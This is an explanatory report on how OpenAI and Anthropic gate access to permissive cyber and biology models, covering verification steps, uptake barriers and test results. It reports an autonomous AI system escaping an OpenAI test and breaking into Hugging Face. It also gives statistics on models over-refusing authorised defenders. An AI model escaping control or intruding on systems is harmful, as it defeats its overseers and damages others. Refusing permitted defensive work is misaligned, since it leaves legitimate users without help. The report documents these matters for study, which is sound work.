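# Tiered Access to Powerful AI Capabilities and the Barriers That Limit Who Uses It

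## What is tiered access, and what stands between an eligible person and its use?

Tiered access means that an AI company gives different users different permissions to use its models. Companies apply it mainly to abilities in hacking and biology, where the same knowledge can help people prevent harm or cause it. An ordinary customer gets a version that blocks risky requests. A customer who proves who they are and what they do can have some of those blocks lifted, or use a stronger model that the company keeps from everyone else.

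Tiered access is needed because a request rarely reveals its purpose. Repairing a computer system and breaking into it both start with finding a flaw, so the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", an example from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), could come from a programmer about to fix the code or a thief about to exploit it. An ability that can serve both purposes is called dual-use. A company that has built one can refuse everyone, which leaves defenders (the people and organisations that protect systems) without it, or serve everyone, including attackers. It can also try to tell its users apart, which requires evidence from outside the request.

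In July 2026 an autonomous AI system that had escaped from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face's staff asked leading commercial models to help analyze more than 17,000 logged events. The models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). The staff had to switch tools in the middle of the emergency, and they finished the investigation on their own machines with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose files anyone, including an attacker, can download). SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports their advice that other defenders have such a model ready beforehand to avoid "guardrail lockout".

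### The parts of a scheme

An access tier is a level of permission that determines which models a person may use and which requests the company blocks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three access tiers above the default tier, which any customer gets without special approval. Suppose a security analyst on the default tier wants Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to check whether a reported flaw is exploitable. A safety classifier, a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, may stop her. She can then apply for Defense Access, the lowest of the three tiers.

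The full set of checks she must pass to reach that tier is called a gate. As an individual, she shows a government-issued photo ID, may take a live selfie, describes her security work and accepts the terms. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and attests to its security controls. Checks on a customer's identity and purpose are called know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a term from banking. OpenAI also uses them, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) describes. A scheme that relaxes blocks for users who have passed such checks is called a trusted access scheme.

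Approval relaxes only some restrictions. Anthropic's cyber tiers leave its biology safeguards in place, and no tier permits extortion or the mass destruction of data. The tier a user reaches can also matter more than whether they have left the default. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports how OpenAI tested a set of sensitive hacking requests at each level. Its general model completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users on the lower trusted tier, while a special model for the upper tier completed 95%. OpenAI built the lower tier for other work, such as malware analysis and code review, so the 2.0% doesn't indicate a fault, but a defender whose job depends on the sensitive requests gains almost nothing by joining that tier.

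Anyone can type a claim of authorisation into a chat, which makes it poor evidence however the model responds. A gate moves the proof out of the conversation to a place where lying is harder. Claiming authorisation in the chat may also make a model more likely to refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that student teams had put to AI models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 21.8% of requests that included a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), against 11.6% of those without one. Part of that gap could come from students explaining themselves more when they asked for something sensitive. But when the researchers removed the statements and tried the same tasks again, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%,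 so the statements themselves caused some of the refusals. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to link such claims with attackers who lie about their role. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may react differently.

### From staged release to gated models

The best-known early attempt to hold back a language model restricted access by time rather than by user. In February 2019 OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2, a text generator, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), this staged release was meant to leave time between versions to weigh risks and benefits. Four research organisations worked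 with the larger models in the meantime. Researchers at Cornell University, for instance, found that in one group of readers 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. By November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model.

It is hard to say how much the delay achieved. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and in November it admitted that it could not know of every threat. Jack Clark, then its policy director, defended the delay more modestly in MIT Technology Review, saying that the field had no historical examples of how to handle high-stakes AI research and that OpenAI was making one.

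In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) explained why holding back files is a poor way to control what people do with a model. A model is a tool, but it is also information, stored in files that people can copy. Anyone with the files can use them for anything and remove the safety features, while anyone without them cannot use the model at all. Disclosing only part of the information cannot enable just the good uses. The developer also cannot take the files back or stop recipients from sharing them.

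Shevlane's alternative, structured access, keeps the model on the developer's servers and lets people use it without getting a copy. It needs controls on use, which determine who may do what. These include software restrictions and procedures such as vetting applicants. It also needs controls on modification and reproduction, so that nobody can get around the rules by altering the model or building a copy. GPT-3 meets this definition because approved users reached it through an online interface, and OpenAI could monitor their use and cut them off. Its predecessor, GPT-2, does not, because OpenAI released the model files. Shevlane already listed tiered access for different kinds of users among the options.

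One objection to structured access is that the developer decides who gets what while having a commercial interest in the decision. Shevlane acknowledges this and responds that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work, with regulators in charge of them instead of companies. In practice, companies control access themselves, although Anthropic reviews applications for its highest cyber tier together with the US government.

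Shevlane wrote mostly about preventing misuse. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, starts instead from the contest between attackers and defenders. It argues that developers should shape who gets advanced cyber abilities so that defenders come out ahead, a strategy it calls differential access. It sets out three approaches.

- **Promote access.** For lower-risk abilities, the developer encourages the widest possible adoption and actively courts important defenders.
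- **Manage access.** For medium-risk abilities, it controls distribution and puts certain defenders first.
- **Deny by default.** For the riskiest abilities, it admits only a select few defenders.

There are no sharp boundaries between the approaches, and the choice depends on what the model can do and on the defender's role and maturity. Even the strictest approach is meant to favour defenders, so an access restriction that stops every attacker can still fail if it also keeps defenders out.

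AI companies began using tiered access in earnest in 2026. OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber pilot in February. In April Anthropic gave selected companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, access to its unreleased Claude Mythos model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). That scheme, Project Glasswing, started with roughly 50 partners, and Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber later in the year to vetted customers only, after rating its hacking ability "Critical", the top level of its safety framework. Both companies also restrict access in biology, with offerings such as OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind and Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists.

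### The uptake chain

A scheme's uptake is the share of eligible people who end up using it. A count of partners or approved users does not show this share. Uptake depends on a chain of steps: eligible, aware, applies, verified, approved, set up, uses, benefits. The table shows how many of 100 eligible people would reach each step, assuming for illustration that 85% of people at each step get past it.

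| Step | What has to happen | People left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Aware | The person learns that the scheme exists and that they qualify | 85 |
| Applies | They decide that it is worth the trouble and send in an application | 72 |
| Verified | The company confirms who they are | 61 |
| Approved | The company accepts their work as a fit for the tier | 52 |
| Set up | Someone turns the access on | 44 |
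| Uses | The person puts it to work | 38 |
| Benefits | The work goes better for it, say because a flaw gets fixed sooner | 32 |

The share of eligible people who benefit is p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇, where each p is the share of people reaching a step who pass it. If every p is 0.85, the result is 0.85⁷, or about 0.32, so about two thirds of eligible people don't benefit even though most people pass each step. Uptake, which counts only the steps up to use, is 38%.

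Different chains can give the same total. Six steps at 95% and one at 44% also leave about 32%. Raising the weak step to 95% would lift that total to 70%, whereas raising any one step to 95% in the even chain would lift it only to 36%. Where people drop out therefore matters a good deal, and an overall figure doesn't show it. An approval rate can also mislead. In the even chain, the company approves 72% of applications, but fewer than four in ten eligible people ever use the tool.

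Verification, approval and set-up are separate steps. Anthropic may confirm an organisation's identity and still turn it down, for example because it mainly serves military or intelligence customers. On most of Anthropic's products, an administrator at an approved organisation must also assign the access to the right group of users. Until that happens, the organisation's analysts face the same blocks as before.

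*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the later steps between eligibility and use in ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing power. Most of these programmes offer general-purpose tools rather than dangerous capabilities, but the administrative process is much the same. Nine of the ten stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access lasted, and seven reported no measure of use or results, though some did count awards. Two separate AI-assisted readings of the programme documents produced the same figures.

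Lavinda also followed one award as its recipient, a workspace for 25 people at a US university whose policy required a review of even free AI tools. Lavinda asked for permission to let supervised students use the workspace with public data. Eighteen days later, the request had a ticket number but no substantive answer. The provider could count the workspace as awarded and the university could count the request as received, but the team still had no clearance for its planned work. One case cannot show how common such delays are, and nobody knows, partly because the measures were missing in seven programmes out of ten.

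### Wrongful exclusion and wrongful admission

A gate can fail by keeping out a legitimate user (wrongful exclusion) or by letting in a user who intends harm (wrongful admission). Wrongful exclusion includes legitimate users who give up as well as those who are rejected. The company has a record of the applicants it rejected, but not of the people who read the requirements and left without applying.

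Classifiers and refusals also exclude legitimate users on the default tier, where Campbell and colleagues measured the effect. Every request in their collection came from a student defending a system in an authorised contest, so every refusal was a mistake. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, including those they answered too vaguely to act on. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing off a computer's weak points) and 34.3% for malware analysis, but zero for log analysis. The refusals fell mostly on defensive work that sounds like attack. The study included no requests from attackers, so it cannot show how much harm the same caution prevented, which we would need to know to judge whether the 12.2% refusal rate is reasonable.

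Wrongful admissions are harder to count because a successful impostor looks like any other customer. Structured access limits the damage because the company can watch for misuse and withdraw permission, which it cannot do with files people have already downloaded, but it cannot undo what the user did before losing access.

Stricter requirements tend to keep out more honest applicants as well as more impostors. If another document is required, some honest applicants will not have it or will not bother to find it. A more accurate check, however, can keep out more impostors while admitting more honest applicants. The stakes also depend on what people do without access. Hugging Face's staff had an open-weight model to fall back on. When the fallback is nearly as good as the gated model, exclusion harms defenders less, but it also hinders attackers less.

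### Three costs that make people stop

Much of the thinking about why eligible people go without comes from research on government services. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) begins with differences in uptake among American public programmes. Nearly everyone who qualifies for Social Security pensions or for Medicare, the health insurance for older people, receives them. The share is about two thirds for food stamps, 50–70% for Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes) and 30–60% for unemployment insurance. Moynihan and colleagues see the central difference as sorting. A programme for only some people has to separate the eligible from the ineligible, and the procedures for doing so create work for applicants. The programmes also differ in other ways, such as their value and reputation, so procedures cannot explain the whole gap. But an AI gate is also meant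 to sort people, and the burdens that come with sorting are of three kinds.

Learning costs are the effort of finding out that an offer exists, whether one qualifies and how to get it. The Earned Income Tax Credit, which pays low-paid workers through the tax system, is large and well known, yet surveys found that 43% of eligible people had not heard of it and that 33% wrongly believed they did not qualify. Similarly, a volunteer who maintains open-source software and receives a refusal from Claude might not know that there is a tier above the default or that individuals may apply for it.

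Compliance costs are the forms, documents and time that an application requires. Moynihan and colleagues consider the evidence strongest for this kind of burden. In a survey of people who did not take part in the food stamp programme, 40% cited the paperwork and 37% cited difficulty finding time around work or family. A quarter of those who had applied and then dropped out blamed the burdens of the process. For tiered AI access, the equivalents are the registration number, the proof of past work and the security controls that an organisation must have in place before it applies.

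Psychological costs are stigma, stress and a sense of losing control over one's affairs. Among people who probably qualified for food stamps but did not receive them, 27% said they would not apply. Many disliked depending on the government or did not want other shoppers to see them paying with the stamps. The evidence that these feelings affect uptake is weaker, as letters designed to reduce the stigma of the tax credit did not increase claims. The shame attached to poverty has no obvious counterpart among security engineers or biologists. Distrust might deter them, since an applicant gives an AI company a passport and a selfie and lets it keep records of sensitive work, but this is a conjecture because no one has asked them.

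A requirement that seems minor to its designer can drive away a surprising number of applicants, because people put off present effort even when the later reward is large, and they tend to stay with what they already have. Moynihan and colleagues stress that many burdens serve legitimate purposes, and keeping a hacking tool from criminals would surely be one. How much a check burdens applicants can also depend on who does the work. Wisconsin once required applicants for public health insurance to provide documents showing that they had no cover available through an employer, but the state later looked this up itself in a private database.

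## How do the cyber schemes sort and verify users?

OpenAI and Anthropic now run similar cyber schemes, with a lower tier for everyday defence and a higher one for authorised attacks, but they developed them differently. OpenAI began with an automated identity check for individuals, then added higher tiers with more permissive models. Anthropic reserved its strongest model for selected partners in Project Glasswing and ran a separate programme that relaxed some of the blocks on its other models. It merged the two programmes in October 2026.

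### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 partly because, it acknowledged, its automated monitors could interrupt honest security work. The monitors checked for suspicious activity on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's most capable hacking model at the time. Individuals could verify their identity to reduce the interruptions, but teams that needed a more permissive model could only express interest in an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also started the scheme because it expected many capable models, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon and wanted defenders to benefit first.

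In April OpenAI added more tiers and put GPT-5.4-Cyber at the top. This version of GPT-5.4 refuses fewer requests and can examine compiled software without the source code. OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it should not decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and it promised clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could automate over time. The criteria on its help page left more room for judgement, because they included the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem as well as identity. An identity check cannot settle those three, and a small organisation that only wants to protect itself may struggle to show the last.

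GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses two requests to illustrate how the access levels differed at that point. The first was for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a published vulnerability in React, a common tool for building websites. The default model refused, but the same model on the trusted tier wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. The second request was for an attack on a live target. The trusted tier refused, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and tested it on a local server. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than the ordinary GPT-5.5.

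In August OpenAI reorganised this access under Daybreak, a security platform it had launched in May. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends as the starting point for most defenders, gives access to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters that screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained for security work, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

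Access within the upper tier has become less uniform with the GPT-6 models. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its general model, with exploit creation blocked. The company planned to open advanced cyber work first to a group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue. On November 5, it released GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised model, to selected Red customers only. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers the same day and would extend GPT-6 Cyber to all of them over the following weeks.

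Two approved Red customers could therefore be working with quite different tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 32.1% on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a remote target. Unlike GPT-5.5-Cyber, GPT-6 Cyber is also more capable than its general counterpart. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* quotes OpenAI as saying that it beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse.

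### What OpenAI checks

An individual seeking Daybreak access must be at least 18 and show a government ID through Persona, an identity-verification company. OpenAI also runs know-your-customer (KYC) checks and considers other trust signals, such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The applicant also needs a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential stored on a small physical device.

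The ID check ties a real person to an account, and the passkey then protects that account from thieves, who would otherwise gain the verified defender's permissions. Any key that meets FIDO, a common standard for secure logins, is accepted. OpenAI announced a deadline of September 1 for individual members, but an OpenAI troubleshooting page lists October 1 for existing users. Members who miss the deadline can still use ChatGPT but return to the default tier.

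The passkey has drawbacks besides its price. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points to one for teams whose programs call the model automatically. If these calls require the key, someone must be present to use it at least once, which is awkward in an emergency. If they do not, an attacker who hijacks a session can bypass the key.

Organisations follow a separate route, in which they can attest that their staff already sign in by a method that resists phishing (tricking someone into giving up a login). OpenAI may ask about their security capabilities, the work they want to do and the workspace they will use. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. An organisation approved for Blue is not automatically approved for Red. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that after approval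 someone must also configure access, by assigning roles in ChatGPT or by enabling Daybreak separately on each project that calls the models from its own software.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level. The rules from that period, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, separated requests that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, from dual-use ones, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Approval lifted blocks only on the dual-use requests. In a rare open admission, Anthropic said it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" and offered an appeal form.

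The current programme has three tiers, and each includes Claude Mythos and the Opus and Sonnet models. The table gives Anthropic's main rules as of early December. Anthropic defines a penetration test as an authorised attempt to break into a system.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Penetration tests, simulated attacks, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
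| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

An organisation that applies for a higher tier and qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while it waits. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

Higher tiers require stricter security controls. For Defense Access, an organisation must use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and replace its API keys, the codes that let software call the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, long-lived keys are no longer accepted and the second proof must resist phishing. Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant logins, and adds company-domain accounts, devices under the organisation's control, limits on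 outgoing network traffic and background checks. Specialized Access adds a single company-wide login system and managed devices with malware protection. These controls make it harder for a thief to use a verified team's permissions, but an organisation with weak security, which may need the help most, has to improve it before it can apply.

Anthropic also requires members to let it retain data so it can detect misuse. This conflicts with zero data retention, an arrangement in which the AI company keeps no record of a customer's requests. Organisations that already have an exemption for the Claude Fable or Mythos models can keep it, but only for work on their own systems. A planned alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would let eligible organisations store the records in cloud infrastructure they control. Anthropic expected it in the autumn, but it was still not generally available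 in early December. OpenAI warned in April that its permissive models might come with similar limits, especially on other companies' platforms, where it can see less of who is asking and why.

In October Anthropic published five considerations that can make an organisation ineligible:

- its main business falls outside defence
- Anthropic cannot confirm who it is or what it does
- its legal and regulatory environment creates a risk that others could divert the capability or compel access to it
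- it primarily serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers
- it does not meet the higher requirements of the tier it wants

An applicant can supply a missing document but can't easily change the country it operates in. Anthropic has since removed this list from the programme page, so a new applicant could spend days on an application without knowing that its location or customers count against it.

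Organisations that use Claude through a cloud provider must also link their cloud account to Anthropic's verification portal, which confirms that the applicant administers the account, and then turn on the tier for that account after approval. The details depend on the provider.

| Route to Claude | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Claude Platform on AWS | Enter the account number and create a verification role in the account |
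| Claude Platform on Google Cloud | Enter the project ID and run a command |
| Google Cloud Agent Platform | Link each project, accept a safety addendum, and turn on data sharing for each model and location |
| Microsoft Foundry | Deploy a Claude model first, then enter two IDs and run commands |
| Amazon Bedrock | Closed for now to organisations without a data retention exemption |
| Other companies' platforms | Ask the platform for an enrolment link; Specialized Access is not available |

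The restriction on Bedrock exists because the service does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, which Anthropic requires by default. OpenAI has offered both Daybreak tiers there since August, according to its *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026). Cloud customers get access to Mythos about five business days after approval.

### What the tiers change in tests

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out a cyber operation with several stages. It tried each challenge five times under the safeguards of each tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports these results:

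| Tier | Blocked trials, out of 50 | Successful trials, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

Under Defense Access, every trial that got past the safeguards succeeded, so the blocks limited the model far more than any lack of skill did. Under Red Team Access, no trials were blocked, and the 16 failures presumably came from the model's lack of skill. The exact figure for Defense Access deserves little weight because there were only ten challenges, and all four successes could have come from a single easy challenge.

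The OpenAI test described earlier shows the same pattern. Daybreak Blue raised the completion rate only from 1.5% to 2%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber reached 95%. Blue adds so little because it removes only the first of two barriers, the outer filters around the model. The second barrier is the model's training, which makes it refuse many requests even without the filters, and only a differently trained model gets past that. Retraining can also fall short. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous upper-tier model, completed 57.3%, and security researchers complained to OpenAI about persistent refusals.

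Both tests cover only offensive work, for which an entry tier unlocks very little. They do not measure malware analysis or incident response, where Blue and Defense Access are supposed to help. The lower tier did make a difference in May, when OpenAI's model wrote a React exploit with trusted-tier access, but this is a single example that OpenAI chose.

A higher completion rate doesn't guarantee better work, either. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on another OpenAI test, which rewarded finding serious flaws and reporting them well. OpenAI suspects that the Cyber model's reports were sometimes too short. A defender who mainly needs to find and describe flaws might gain nothing from moving up to Red.

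The value of a tier also depends on what attackers can use. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who run open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The 2% figure makes that complaint plausible for offensive testing, but measuring the disadvantage would require a comparison with those open models.

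### A lone researcher

A researcher who looks for software flaws in her spare time and reports them for rewards first has to find out that a trusted tier exists (a learning cost). Whether she does could depend on how the default model responds to her. In OpenAI's React example, the model could either give a warning that directed the user to the trusted access scheme, or politely refuse and offer safer help without mentioning the scheme.

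An applicant must turn on Advanced Account Security, OpenAI's stricter login setting, and register a physical key before OpenAI will start the identity check. These steps are compliance costs, in money as well as time. She then has to give her ID to Persona, a company she may never have heard of. This is another compliance cost and perhaps a psychological one, although nobody has measured how applicants feel about it.

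A user's email address can be enough to block access. Advanced Account Security is not available for accounts that a company manages or for those on a domain that a company has claimed, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, one user describes having had trusted access since April through a work address that turned out to be ineligible for the setting. OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal address. The user opened a new account and passed Persona's check, but then got a message that OpenAI could not verify their identity or that the account was ineligible.

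Users can also lose access after they are approved. In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, users report that this happened to them and that they could not verify again. OpenAI has said that it removed access from some individual accounts while correcting a technical issue in its verification process. It called this its own error, apologised and invited the affected users to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. A few complaints cannot show how often this happens, but users who reapply face the compliance costs twice, and the stress of not knowing whether the second attempt will work (a psychological cost).

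Anthropic's route is shorter. On a paid plan, the researcher mainly has to pass the ID check and describe her work (compliance costs). Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and access then turns on automatically. She has to choose correctly between verifying as an individual and as a business (a learning cost), because she cannot edit or cancel the application after sending it. Anthropic will also retain data from her sessions, which may include flaws she has not yet reported, and she might dislike that (a psychological cost).

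The access she can get depends on the company. Anthropic offers individuals only Defense Access, and Help Net Security describes the eligible researchers as those with a record of reporting vulnerabilities, which a beginner lacks. If she writes exploits for work, she cannot get Red Team Access without joining an organisation, however skilled she is. OpenAI accepts approved individuals for both Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

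### A utility with two IT staff

A small water company with two IT staff first has to work out which tier it needs, if any (a learning cost). Anthropic says that Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure, and that running such infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access, though that tier sounds like the right one. Much of the staff's daily work, such as sorting through security alerts and patching known flaws, needs no special access.

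If they do apply, the owner of the company's Claude account has to submit the application, with the company's registration details and a statement about its security controls (compliance costs). The December 15 rules add to this work, because two people who also look after the billing system and office printers may have to introduce phishing-resistant logins, which a large firm may already have. They might also hesitate to describe weaknesses in a water plant's controls to an outside company that keeps records (a psychological cost).

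The set-up depends on the company's plan. On a Team plan, access turns on automatically for every user. An Enterprise plan requires more compliance work. The administrator has to create or edit a custom role, choose the groups, attach the access to the role, and check that each approved person holds a custom role, because built-in roles do not count. A company that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock probably cannot join for now.

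The utility could avoid most of this by letting a security firm do the work. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme in which approved partners, including Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cisco, use Daybreak models on their customers' behalf. The partner goes through the check and keeps access to the model, while the customer gets help finding and fixing flaws. This is probably the most realistic option for two busy people, if they know about it (a learning cost) and can pay the partner. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page also offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to infrastructure operators, local governments, community banks and others. Registering interest means filling in another form (a compliance cost).

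### A penetration-testing firm

A firm that breaks into its clients' systems with their permission needs access to an upper tier, because the entry tiers block most of its core work. Anthropic asks such a firm for one proof of its professional standing, in the firm's own name, which can be a testing accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident-response teams), or a recent credit for discovering a listed vulnerability. An established firm can probably supply a link to this proof within minutes.

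A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. These requirements impose compliance costs. A firm less than a year old with only one tester fails two of them, however good its work is. Background checks on staff are also compulsory, and some employees may resent them, which is a psychological cost.

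The instructions take some study (a learning cost). The listed controls for Red Team Access include API keys that the firm replaces every seven days, but the set-up guide for Anthropic's developer console requires API keys to be off. Every administrator of the organisation counts towards the 75-user limit, and if the firm exceeds it, all of its workspaces lose access until the number comes down. The firm can add only members of the team named in its application.

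At OpenAI, the firm would have to apply for Daybreak Red even if it already had approval for Blue. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that OpenAI has added IP allowlisting, which limits use to pre-approved network addresses, for high-risk tools in the Red tier. Complying could be inconvenient for testers who travel to client sites.

The largest hurdle at Anthropic comes after approval, because Red Team Access by default covers only work on a testing firm's own systems. Client work, which is how such a firm earns its money, needs a second application, submitted after the first is approved. The firm must explain how the service works and who operates the model, and name a company officer who signs off (compliance costs). Its own staff must run the model and review the results, and clients may see only the finished product. Anthropic aims to decide within about a week, so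 the firm would wait at least three weeks for both reviews if they met their targets, and Red Team Access reviews are currently running late. A firm that uses its access for a client before the second approval breaks the programme's terms, and Anthropic can remove it from the programme.

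## How do the biology schemes sort and verify users?

OpenAI's biology schemes admit organisations and university labs, which then give their own scientists access. Individuals can't join on their own, whereas in cybersecurity a lone researcher can reach a lower tier with a photo ID and a description of her work. Anthropic also offers its strongest model for biology to vetted organisations.

Biology schemes check users partly because the content of a request is a poor guide to danger. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) point out in *Know Your Scientist* that screening software can compare a new gene or protein sequence with those of known pathogens, but a novel design may resemble none of them, and no tool can reliably predict from a sequence whether it will cause disease. They conclude that a company should ask whether it can trust the user.

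Research institutions already do part of the vetting when they hire, train and supervise scientists. At Stanford University, a biosafety panel reviews every project that uses agents in Risk Group 2 or higher (broadly, microbes that can make people ill), and it can withhold approval, according to Stanford's *APB Charge 2024* (2024). People with a legitimate need also tend to hold an institutional post. Most biological designs have no practical effect until someone tests them in a laboratory. Few people can use a laboratory without an employer or a collaborator, whereas someone looking for software flaws needs only a computer.

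The argument is weaker for work that involves no laboratory experiments. A bioinformatician can analyse public genome data at home, and an institution's biosafety panel would have little oversight of it.

Affiliation is also weak evidence of purpose. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a user at a military research institute who asked Claude to draft a grant application for making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. After Claude refused, the user tried less restricted models through VPNs, which hide a user's location. A check that required only an institute's email address would have admitted this person. Another of Anthropic's cases involved the automated design of toxic venom peptides, but venom research can also produce medicines. Scientists developed captopril, a common blood pressure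 drug, from components of snake venom.

### OpenAI's routes

In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. It now offers them several ways around those safeguards.

| Route | What it opens | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's general models, for biology work | Organisations |
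| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | A biology model for everyday research | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement |
| GPT-Rosalind Research | Biology models for frontier research | The same organisations, after a further review |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | GPT-Rosalind, but not through an API (an interface that lets software call the model) | Labs at US universities |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Free use of GPT-Rosalind through the API | Teams with a defensive project |

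Trusted Access for Biology Research covers work such as vaccine development, genomics and public health. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the person who applies must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The form also asks the organisation to attest that it has:

- policies and channels for reporting misconduct
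- basic controls against misuse by its own staff, such as regular reviews of who has access
- a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees the use of the programme

The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. If an employee breaks the terms and a third party sues OpenAI as a result, the organisation must also cover OpenAI's damages and legal fees. The only exception is for government entities that the law forbids from agreeing to this indemnity.

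An attestation is weak evidence, since a dishonest applicant can tick the same boxes as an honest one. It does give OpenAI legal leverage, because false information breaches the contract and OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. But an honest professor cannot accept an indemnity on a university's behalf. The signatory must declare that the organisation has given all its required internal approvals, which probably means involving the legal office. In the case Lavinda followed, a university had produced only a ticket number after 18 days, even though the request involved no dangerous capability and no indemnity.

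GPT-Rosalind is a separate family of models that OpenAI built for life science research. The Discovery tier uses the Rosalind 5.5 model for everyday work, such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier includes GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of approved organisations can use. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Research users therefore get lighter monitoring in exchange for a more demanding review before access.

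OpenAI judges organisations by the public benefit of their research, their governance and their security, according to OpenAI's *Request access*. The governance criteria largely repeat the attestations above. The security criteria require an organisation to give access only to people with a defined and approved need, and to withdraw it promptly when the need ends.

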